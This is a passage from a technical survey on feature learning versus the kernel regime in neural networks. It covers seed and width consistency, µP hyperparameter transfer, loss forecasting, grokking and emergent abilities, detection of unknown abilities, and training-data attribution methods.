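The largest gaps concern the systems that safety researchers care about most. In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues ask whether any class of solvable models can combine depth with nonlinear functions and help explain attention and normalisation layers, or reinforcement learning. They also report that no framework can robustly predict, from the dataset and the architecture, how fast a realistic model's loss will fall with scale. They expect a first-principles understanding of language models to take considerable time, and until then they expect theory to explain separate parts of training, such as how to scale a learning rate. Even with a complete theory of this kind, an auditor might not be able to tell what a feature means, because concepts such as "dog" or "cat" are very hard to express as mathematical functions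 of the input.

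## Do feature-learning runs agree across random seeds and model sizes?

Feature-learning runs agree closely enough that developers can predict some properties of a large run from other runs, without solving any equations. The runs agree most on the average loss and the best learning rate. They agree less late in training, when data is repeated, and on scores for particular tasks.

### Variation between seeds

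A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. If the bank trained its loan model twice with different seeds, one version might accept an applicant whom the other rejects.

Infinitely wide networks still disagree in this way under the NTK parameterization, but under µP every seed leads to the same function in the limit. At width n, a µP network's prediction typically differs from that limit by about 1/√n, so its variance across seeds is about 1/n.

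Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how this variance depends on the strength of feature learning at fixed width. For the kernel limit, they subtracted each network's starting output, which left only the differences between the networks' kernels.

The linear network f(x) = (α/n)·(a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)·x shows how feature learning can reduce variation between seeds. Its NTK is proportional to Q, the sum of the squared weights. At the start, Q varies between seeds by about 1/√n of its size, or 6% at a width of 256, and this variation remains in the kernel regime. Training with feature learning adds the same amount, 4n²/α², to Q² for every seed, which reduces the relative variation in the final kernel by a factor of 1 + 1/α². At this width, the variation falls to 3% for α = 1 and 0.06% for α = 0.1.

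The process corrects itself because a network whose kernel starts out too small learns more slowly, so its error lasts longer and makes the kernel grow more. Bordelon and Pehlevan found a similar effect in nonlinear two-layer networks. Stronger feature learning increased the noise entering the kernel at each moment, but interactions between fluctuations at different times more than offset the increase.

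The test of the theory used 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, all trained on the same single example. Every network eventually fitted that example, so the variance of their outputs on it fell to zero. On a second input, the variance grew during training and then levelled off, at a lower value when feature learning was stronger.

Roberts and Yaida's opposite finding applies to the NTK parameterization, where increasing feature learning means making the network deeper or narrower.

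The benefit is less clear in larger problems. In a two-layer linear network, the variance of the training error grows with the number of examples divided by the width. Stronger feature learning still reduces this variance, but the calculation becomes inaccurate when the number of examples is close to the width, and real datasets have far more examples than any layer has neurons. In a linear network of depth four, stronger feature learning produced a higher temporary peak in the variance of the training error, but the variance of the final NTK, relative to its squared average, still fell.

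Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At a width of 64, stronger feature learning lowered the variance of the outputs and barely affected accuracy. But narrow networks trained more slowly than wide ones even after averaging over eight seeds, so part of the difference between widths is systematic. Some seeds could also acquire an ability that others do not, even when the average variance is low.

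### Agreement across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained µP networks of many widths and compared their losses, individual predictions and internal representations. Most runs used only one pass through the data or randomly altered copies of the images. The table gives the approximate width at which the loss curves came close to those of the widest networks.

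| Training data | Network | Training length | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M | ResNet-18 | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Four-layer transformer | One pass | 4,000 |

These widths are realistic. The largest version of GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

To compare individual predictions, the researchers tracked the logit of the correct answer on particular test examples throughout training. A logit is the raw score a network gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. They also measured how far each network's logits were from the widest network's over a larger test set. This distance shrank steadily with width on all three datasets.

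They compared the networks' internal representations using the distribution of the inputs to a layer's neurons, the feature kernels and, in transformers, the attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on the others. All of these became more alike as the width grew. This means that the networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, although a given neuron need not have the same role in two networks. A finding about a layer as a whole is therefore more likely to carry over than a finding about one neuron.

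On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. The same happened to the loss curves of larger transformers trained on C4, a collection of web text. Wider networks kept up for longer. The gap shrank as a power of the width n, but the exponent depended on the task and did not match the 1/n scaling that a leading-order correction predicts. Averaging several narrow networks did not close the gap. In smaller experiments, narrow and wide networks had kernels with nearly the same eigenvalues, but more of the target lay in the slow-to-learn modes of the narrow networks' kernels.

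Results also differed when networks trained repeatedly on the same images. After many passes through 200,000 images, their training losses still differed at the largest widths, although their test losses converged. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were replaced with noise, test results also varied widely, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wide ones.

Vyas and colleagues also compared µP with the NTK parameterization, using four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that behaved identically at a width of 128. As width increased, the µP networks trained slightly faster and approached their limit sooner, while the NTK-parameterized networks trained more slowly and performed worse. The scaling that preserves feature learning therefore gave more consistent results at practical widths, partly because NTK-parameterized networks lose feature learning as they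 widen. For that reason, the comparison does not show that networks already deep in the kernel regime would disagree with one another.

### Copying a learning rate from a small model

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Finding good values takes many training runs, which would require too much compute for a very large model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, showed that under µP, developers can find good values on a small model and use them for the large one.

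The first step is to write the large model under µP, whose rules depend on the optimiser. Adam, which is widely used for language models, changes each weight by about the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. If a neuron's n incoming weights each move by η in line with the activations, its input changes by about nη. The learning rates for the weights between hidden layers and for the output weights must therefore fall as 1/n, while the rate for the input weights stays constant.

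Transformers also need a change to attention, which compares two lists of d numbers by their inner product. The usual rule divides this product by √d, the right scale for random lists. Training makes the lists correlated, so the product grows in proportion to d, and µP divides by d instead.

The developer then shrinks the model, trains many copies with different hyperparameters, and uses the best combination for the large model. If the small model has a width of 256 and the large one 4,096, the base learning rate stays the same, but the µP rule divides the actual rate for the hidden layers by 16.

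In a small image classifier under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under µP it stayed almost the same. *Tensor Programs V* reports two larger tests:

| | BERT-large | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the small model | 13 million | 40 million |
| Parameters in the large model | 350 million | 6.7 billion |
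| Cost of the search | About one full BERT-large training run | 7% of the large model's training |
| Loss with copied hyperparameters | 1.683 | 1.98 |
| Loss with the original hyperparameters | 1.731 | 2.03 |

On BERT-large, copying the small model's hyperparameters without µP made training diverge. The GPT-3 comparison is harder to interpret because the baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the µP model was trained at higher numerical precision after lower precision caused repeated divergences. The result shows that the method works at this size, but not how much of the improvement came from better hyperparameters.

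Some settings do not transfer. The right amount of dropout or weight decay, which can limit overfitting, depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The best initial size of the weights did not transfer well between depths. Even for settings that did transfer, the small model had to exceed some minimum size and training length.

### Why copying works

Copying a learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only if the same rate is best for both. The large model must also reach a lower final loss, or there would be no reason to train it. *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why, as models grow, the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller size than the loss does.

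*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a precise condition for when searching for a learning rate on a small model beats searching directly on a larger one. Suppose the best achievable loss at width n is within about n^(−a) of its infinite-width value, and the best learning rate is within about n^(−b) of its own limit. Near the optimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the learning rate, so copying the rate from width n to a very wide model raises the loss by about n^(−2b). Searching on the small model is therefore better if and only if 2b is greater than a.

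Four-layer transformers trained with Adam on Wikitext-103 appear to meet this condition. Their loss approached its limit only as about n^(−0.52), where n is the width, but the best learning rate at width 128 was still essentially optimal at width 2,048.

To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split each weight matrix's update into separate directions and ranked them by how much they changed the loss. The top 60 directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed almost the same amount at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, but this depended little on the learning rate. This suggests that the directions shared by all widths determine the best learning rate, while the others make wider networks better. The evidence is qualitative, since measuring the exact rates in realistic models would take too much computation.

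µP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks to decide whether a list of 64 numbers had more than the median length, a function that is hard for such networks to approximate. The best learning rate kept drifting with width, and copying it seemed to offer no advantage. In another artificial task, the best rate jumped at a width of 8,192, so results from narrower networks were misleading. Transfer was also less stable when they trained the transformers with Muon, a newer optimiser.

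Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, question whether µP's rationale holds for most of training. µP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. A wider network would then need smaller updates, relative to its weights, to change its activations by the same proportion. In Llama-style language models with up to a billion parameters, the assumption held only briefly before the updates and the weights lined up with the inputs about equally well at every width.

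One reason is that each batch contained about a million tokens (words or parts of words), while the layers had at most a few thousand inputs. With so many tokens per update, interference between them outweighs each token's effect on its own output. Later in training, the weights also consist mostly of past updates, so they line up with the inputs much as new updates do.

After this change, networks of different widths need updates of the same size relative to their weights, and weight decay can keep this relative size constant across widths. Updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. The relative size of an update is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose a developer makes a network 16 times wider, with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1 at the original width. µP reduces η to 0.00025. In the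 usual version of weight decay, λ stays at 0.1, so the relative updates end up four times smaller. "Independent" weight decay raises λ to 1.6, which leaves ηλ and the relative updates unchanged.

Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well with the independent version and poorly with the usual one. They argue that µP helps mainly at the start of training, when it acts as extra warmup, a period of smaller steps before the full learning rate. Raising the learning rate exponentially at the start sometimes gave the same benefit without µP's scaling, though training was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work as well.

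Their results apply to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and mostly to long runs with large batches. They weaken the case for relying on infinite-width theory alone to trust transfer far outside the tested range, but they don't undermine the use of small runs to choose a learning rate.

### One curve for several model sizes

Vyas and colleagues saw agreement fade as training continued because they compared networks after the same number of steps. Developers usually train larger models for longer. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* and found that the loss curves had the same shape at every size.

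In one study, researchers trained µP transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on chess games and synthetic images, giving each model the amount of data that made the best use of its computation. From each loss they subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss, which scaling cannot remove. They then divided each curve by its final value and measured time as a fraction of the run. The resulting curves almost coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, model sizes differed less than seeds at a single size did, for as much as the last half of training.

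A simple formula accounts for this when the learning rate is constant. Suppose the loss after t tokens in a model with p parameters is

L = L₀ + t^(−µ) + p^(−ν)

where L₀ is the irreducible loss and µ and ν are constants (µ here has nothing to do with µP). The most efficient training length keeps the second and third terms in a fixed ratio, r, at the end of every run. At a fraction x of the run, the reducible loss divided by its final value is then

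(r·x^(−µ) + 1) / (r + 1)

which does not contain p. With r = 1 and µ = 0.5, for example, a model of any size has 1.5 times its final reducible loss a quarter of the way through training. Qiu and colleagues also used a model of the noise in gradient descent to explain why the collapse survives other learning rate schedules.

The collapse is a sensitive test of whether a developer has scaled a model correctly. When Qiu and colleagues trained seven-layer fully connected networks with the same learning rate at every width instead of µP, the curves separated, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. The chess models' curves also separated when the data grew too quickly with model size.

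Dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels some of the random variation, because a run that is unlucky near the end of training tends to finish with a high loss too. It also means that the collapse cannot forecast a large model's final loss, the quantity a developer most wants to know in advance, before training begins. During a run, though, a developer could use the shared curve and an estimate of the irreducible loss to predict the final loss. Qiu and colleagues' models were small and mostly differed only in width, so this would need testing on larger ones.

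### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that developers can predict the final loss of larger language models from models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after an extensive search for good hyperparameters. With 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size, there was no reliable trend. With 256, a curve fitted to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million.

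Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random combinations of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Small models therefore need the most thorough search, but they also take the least compute to train.

Extrapolating much further was unreliable. Curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data and then diverged, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed. These differences could change which design seemed better. When Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, one design stayed ahead if both had the same irreducible loss, but the other eventually overtook it, at sizes beyond those they tested, if each had its own.

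Even an accurate forecast of the loss is little help in predicting particular abilities, such as scoring applications in a rare language. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance rose and fell, jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss fell, or showed too much noise or too little trend for a forecast.

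The pattern also depended on how researchers measured it. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured loss on computer code. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

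The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and better methods might raise it. The analysis also included no kernel-regime models for comparison, so it does not show that feature learning causes the irregularity.

Loss can still be a good guide for choosing between designs. Models trained on the same data to equal pretraining loss tend to have similar abilities, even when they differ in size or architecture. In the 2026 experiments, this held for both placements of the normalisation layers, on several tasks that small models can partly solve. A developer can therefore expect the design with the lower loss to do better on most tasks, but cannot predict its score on any of them. If the training data also differs, the model with the lower loss may not be the better one.

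## Does feature learning make abilities appear suddenly?

Feature learning can make an ability appear suddenly, because features grow slowly while they are weak. The loss stays almost flat while a feature builds up, then drops once the feature is strong enough to affect the output. In the kernel regime, with squared loss and small steps, the training loss cannot plateau and then drop in this way, although accuracy on new examples can still jump late.

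### A product of two weights

The smallest deep linear network is f(x) = a·w·x. When it trains on one example, x = 1 with a target of 1, using squared loss and very small steps, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error, 1 − aw. If both weights start at 0.01, they barely move at first. As each grows, it speeds up the other, until the output aw approaches the target. The table compares this network with a linear model, f(x) = b·x, whose single weight starts at zero.

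| Time | Squared error of b·x | Output of a·w·x | Squared error of a·w·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

The linear model improves most at the start. The product's error falls by only 8% of its initial value in the first three units of time, then by another 83% in the next two. Starting both weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau, delaying the halfway point from 4.6 to 6.9. The drop is no slower, and the output still takes 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90% of the target.

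The plateau also depends on the training regime. If a starts at 10 and w at 0, the output again starts at zero, but the NTK on this example, a² + w², stays within 0.02% of 100. The network is then in the kernel regime, and its error falls exponentially from the first step.

With squared loss and small steps, the training loss of any linearised model is a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each eigenmode. Each falls fastest at the start, so their sum does too. If the loss under these conditions stays flat and then steepens on a linear time axis, the kernel must have changed. But researchers often plot training time on a logarithmic scale, where even a single decaying exponential looks like a plateau followed by a drop.

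### Hidden progress on parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied networks learning the parity of k inputs out of n, with fresh random examples at every step. It tested many kinds of network, including ordinary two-layer networks, transformers and single neurons with a sine activation. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, for a long time and then fell quickly.

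Training doesn't seem to find the right inputs by searching at random. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights also had similar loss curves even when they saw different examples.

Barak and colleagues found progress inside the networks instead. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose throughout the plateau, but it behaved differently when the labels were noise.

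The weights can make progress because the average gradient is already slightly different for the relevant inputs than for the others. For a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, with an even number k of relevant inputs out of n, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), or 0.001 for four relevant inputs out of 100. Training gradually amplifies this difference.

They also analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum is over its own group of inputs, only one of which is relevant. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, much as in the two-weight example. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights grow as 1/(1 − t), reaching 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99.

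The irrelevant inputs in each group add noise of about the square root of the group's size, which hides the relevant input at first. With 100 inputs per group, the error stays above 49% for roughly 72% of the time the network needs to reach zero error. With 10,000 inputs per group, it stays above 49% for about 97% of that time.

Some of these networks had to learn features, because they were so narrow that no fixed kernel with a comparable number of features could fit every such parity. But feature learning did not always produce a plateau. In two of the wider networks with polynomial activations, the error fell steadily from the start.

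### Grokking as a passage between regimes

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly does well on them. In Kim's *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a two-layer network learned addition modulo 17, which works like addition on a clock with 17 hours. It fitted all 158 training sums after about 400 steps, but took about 10,500 steps to get 90% of the remaining sums right.

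*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay in grokking as a transition from the kernel regime to feature learning. The network first fits the data roughly as its linearised model would, using initial features that suit the task poorly. Its features keep changing slowly, and it generalises once they match the task. This requires a dataset large enough for a network with learned features to generalise, but too small for the initial kernel to do so.

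The paper's main example is a two-layer network learning the square of the input's component along a single direction in D-dimensional space. The starting kernel needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn this function, where ε sets the strength of the quadratic part of the activation function. With D = 100 and ε = 0.25, that is 20,000 examples, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D.

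The kernel's eigenvalue is 0.01 for linear functions and 0.00005 for quadratic ones. The network therefore first fits the labels with linear functions, which raises its test loss. The loss falls later, when the weights line up with the relevant direction. The delayed drop occurred without weight decay and while the weights grew, so theories that attribute grokking to shrinking weights cannot explain it.

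To test the account, Kumar and colleagues varied the output multiplier α. A larger α makes training lazier. A large α lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. Changing α also controlled the delay in a network trained on handwritten digits, a network trained to imitate another network, and a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, where the delay almost disappeared at α = 0.15.

Another test kept α fixed and used eigenvectors of the starting NTK as the labels. The network generalised immediately on the strongest eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. This supports the idea that the delay depends on how well the starting features suit the task.

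### Evidence for and against this account

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the account with a mathematical analysis in which training first moves quickly to the kernel-regime solution and then drifts slowly towards the feature-learning one. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what could drive the drift. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting its targets exactly. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, it leaves a fraction

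2λ / (k + 2λ)

of each mode unlearned, where λ is the strength of weight decay in suitable units and k is the mode's NTK eigenvalue. With λ = 0.001, the remaining error is 0.2% for a mode with eigenvalue 1 and 50% for one with eigenvalue 0.002. Every training label can be correct while this error remains. The error keeps changing the NTK, and can strengthen the weak modes that the task needs.

The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in grids of 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers. They also found that the NTK of a network learning addition modulo 97 became more organised around the task after the network fitted its training data.

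As they acknowledge, the timing alone does not show that feature learning causes grokking, because fixed features can produce the same pattern. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear in its parameters. When a model has more parameters than examples, the training data leaves some directions in the weights undetermined. Gradient descent quickly adjusts the weights along the directions that affect the training error, but only weight decay shrinks the random starting values along the others.

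For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, the error along a direction with eigenvalue 1 falls by 90% in about 22 steps. A direction that the data does not constrain takes about 23,000 steps to shrink by 90%. Test performance can therefore improve long after the training error has vanished, even though no feature has changed.

Grokking through feature learning can also happen without a neural network. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes work by Mallinar and co-authors in which a kernel method that repeatedly updates its features grokked modular arithmetic.

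*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) disputes the transformer evidence. Kumar and colleagues' method divides the learning rate by α² to keep update sizes comparable. This works for plain gradient descent on squared loss, but AdamW already cancels most of α's effect on update size. At α = 0.1, the rule makes the learning rate 100 times larger and, in common software, strengthens weight decay by the same factor. Either change alone can shorten the delay.

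When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and transformers with a larger α generalised sooner. Their features also changed throughout training, without an initial kernel-like phase. These results undermine α as evidence about laziness in that setting, but they don't affect the polynomial example, because it used plain gradient descent and squared loss.

The order of events is also uncertain. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) assumes that a network has already learned features by the time it memorises its training data, and attributes the remaining delay to a further change in the direction of its weights. The paper calls this compatible with Kumar and colleagues' account. But if the network has already switched to feature learning by the time it memorises the data, the switch cannot explain the remaining delay. Their account is therefore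 well supported for some small networks, but not as a general explanation of grokking.

### Runs with and without an ability

Grokking happens within a single training run, but developers also see abilities appear between one model size and the next. The random seed can determine the size at which this happens. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

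The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. But a developer who trains one model of each size sees only one random outcome for each. If the chance of success rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes, the developer's curve may jump at any of them, or not at all.

The split appeared abruptly. No one-layer model learned the longer sums, however wide, while some deeper models did. A model may therefore need a minimum capacity to learn the ability, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

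Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the 80 runs, each with a different random seed, stayed near 0% accuracy, while others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing among four options. When they made up more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or above. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they learned to answer in the required format, which is much simpler than knowing the answers.

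*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten complete training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average.

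The models began to succeed as new attention patterns appeared, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the first successful checkpoint to the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. This links the jump to a particular internal change, but they did not compare these models with kernel-regime ones.

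### How much of a jump comes from the metric?

Schaeffer and co-authors argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score a test. Suppose the bank counts a completed form as correct only if all 20 fields are right. If errors in different fields are independent, raising the accuracy per field from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct forms from 1% to 36%. At 99% per field, the share is 82%. The form score seems to jump, although the model has improved steadily at filling in fields.

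This explains some jumps, but not all. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and co-authors themselves found that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with strong breakthroughs still showed them under continuous metrics (BIG-Bench is a large collection of tests). When Zhao and colleagues scored the addition task by the loss on each answer's worst token instead of by exact match, the runs still fell into two groups. The Qwen runs also fell into two groups when scored by their loss on the exam answers, although their pretraining loss was distributed smoothly around a single peak.

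A continuous metric does not always remove a jump. The two-weight network's squared error is continuous, yet most of its fall happens in a short time. But the logarithm of the network's output rises almost in a straight line during the plateau, because the output doubles about every 0.35 units of time. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on such a plot, so some progress may have preceded the jumps they observed.

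### Can internal measurements give a warning?

Someone who measured the two-weight network's output at times 1 and 2 could extrapolate its exponential growth and predict that it would be halfway to the target at time 4.3. This forecast is close to the true time of 4.6 because the observer knows what to measure and how it grows.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) found a comparable early sign in networks learning addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in all 20 runs, while accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%. At various points, the researchers fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training examples. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features were useful well before the network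 used them properly.

Other studies have found gradual changes in transformers during plateaus. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), small transformers' attention gradually moved towards the pattern required for the task before the loss fell. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained probes, which are simple models that predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. On ten algorithmic tasks, the probes detected useful intermediate features that formed while the loss barely improved. Disrupting a single feature could greatly reduce performance, so the networks relied on these features.

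All these measurements require knowing the task. Refitting the output layer requires labelled examples, measuring attention requires the correct pattern, and probing requires a quantity to test for. Baherwani and colleagues could identify the relevant attention heads only by comparing checkpoints from before and after the jump.

### Looking for an unknown ability

An auditor who does not know which ability to expect has fewer options, because better metrics help only after someone has written a test for the ability. The total loss does not need such a test, but it can hide a jump in one ability because it combines the effects of many.

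Suppose a model learns abilities one at a time, each suddenly, and the kth ability accounts for a share of the initial loss proportional to 1/k². After the model learns k abilities, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/k. Learning the 101st ability removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, so the loss curve looks smooth even though the model learns each ability suddenly. A forecast that the loss will fall smoothly therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's abilities will change smoothly.

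Measuring the loss separately on different outputs can recover some of this information. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a synthetic task in which each of 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. The loss on each output bit dropped suddenly when the network learned that bit's rule, and these drops happened at different times. An auditor could record a language model's loss on many individual tokens and look for groups that suddenly become predictable together. The auditor would not need to name the ability in advance, but the recorded text would have to contain cases that use it. The auditor would also detect a jump only after it had happened.

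Some internal measurements need no task-specific test, including the distance the weights have moved and the local learning coefficient. The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of weight settings that meet a loss limit shrinks as the limit is lowered, and a lower value indicates a simpler solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) estimated it from training data alone and found that it tracked the onset of generalisation in small networks learning modular addition. A language model learns many things at once, so an auditor might learn from a change in either quantity that something is happening, but not whether the model is getting better at grammar or gaining a dangerous new skill.

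Repeating smaller runs with different seeds can reveal abilities that a single run lacks, provided that the tests cover them. But even ten runs without an ability are only weak evidence that other runs would lack it. If each run had a 26% chance of acquiring the ability, all ten would fail to acquire it about 5% of the time, and a larger model could have a higher chance of acquiring it.

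## In which regime can behaviour be traced to training data?

In the kernel regime, anyone who has the training set and the starting weights can calculate exactly how removing a given training record would change a model's output. For networks that learn features, the best methods can estimate this change accurately over short stretches of training, but have been inaccurate over longer ones.

### Deleting a record from a kernel model

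The closed-form solution for squared loss makes a linearised model's output a weighted sum over its training examples. If the output starts at zero, the score of a new applicant x is

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

where the coefficients c are K(X, X)⁻¹Y. Deleting a record removes one row and one column from the matrix K(X, X). The other similarities stay the same, because the kernel does not depend on the training data, so the same formula gives the new score without any retraining.

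Suppose the bank has three records. Records 1 and 2 come from applicants who repaid (label 1), and record 3 from one who defaulted (label −1). Each record has a similarity of 1 to itself. Records 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to record 3. A new applicant has a similarity of 0.9 to records 1 and 2 and 0.2 to record 3. The coefficients are 0.56, 0.56 and −1, so the three records contribute 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2 to a score of 0.8.

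| Records deleted | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Record 1 contributes 0.5 to the score, but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.1, because record 2 makes up most of the difference. In general, the effect of deleting a record is the weight of its label in the new applicant's score, multiplied by the error that a model trained without the record would make on it. Record 1 has a weight of 0.5, and a model trained on the other two records would predict 0.8 for it, an error of 0.2, so the effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The weight and the error both come from the inverse matrix that the bank has already calculated.

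Deleting records 1 and 2 together changes the score by five times the sum of their separate effects. An auditor who tested one record at a time would miss how much the score depends on the pair. The formula gives the exact effect of deleting any group, but the auditor still has to choose which groups to test.

### Influence functions and TRAK

An influence function extends this linear reasoning to ordinary networks. It measures how the model responds to a tiny change in a record's weight in the training loss, and assumes that removing the record entirely would have a proportional effect. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the influence of a training record z on the loss for a test example as

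−∇L(test)·H⁻¹∇L(z)

where L is the loss on one example and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the shift in the parameters when z gains weight, and the dot product turns that shift into a change in the test loss. A positive value means that the record is harmful. To estimate the effect of deleting one of n records, one multiplies by −1/n.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Real networks have many minima, and training often stops before reaching one, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore often replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is derived by treating the network as linear in its parameters around the trained weights, and add a small constant to its diagonal. This matrix has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so methods such as EK-FAC approximate it layer by layer.

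Even for a linear model, the influence-function estimate differs from the true effect of deleting a record. In the three-record example, the estimate would be zero for every record, because the model fits each label exactly and ∇L(z) is zero. If a ridge penalty prevents an exact fit, the estimate is 1 − h times the true effect, where h is the share of a record's fitted output that comes from its own label. The difference is negligible when h is small.

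*TRAK* (2023), by Park and co-authors, is another method based on linearisation. It starts from the observation that kernel regression with a finite network's empirical NTK approximates the network well. The method calculates the gradient for each example, compresses it with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products, and applies the influence formula for a linear model to the compressed gradients. It then averages the results over several trained models. The compression seems fairly harmless. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) tested such a projection on an image classifier and a language model, and found that large changes in kernel similarity were exponentially rare.

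### MAGIC and the linear datamodelling score

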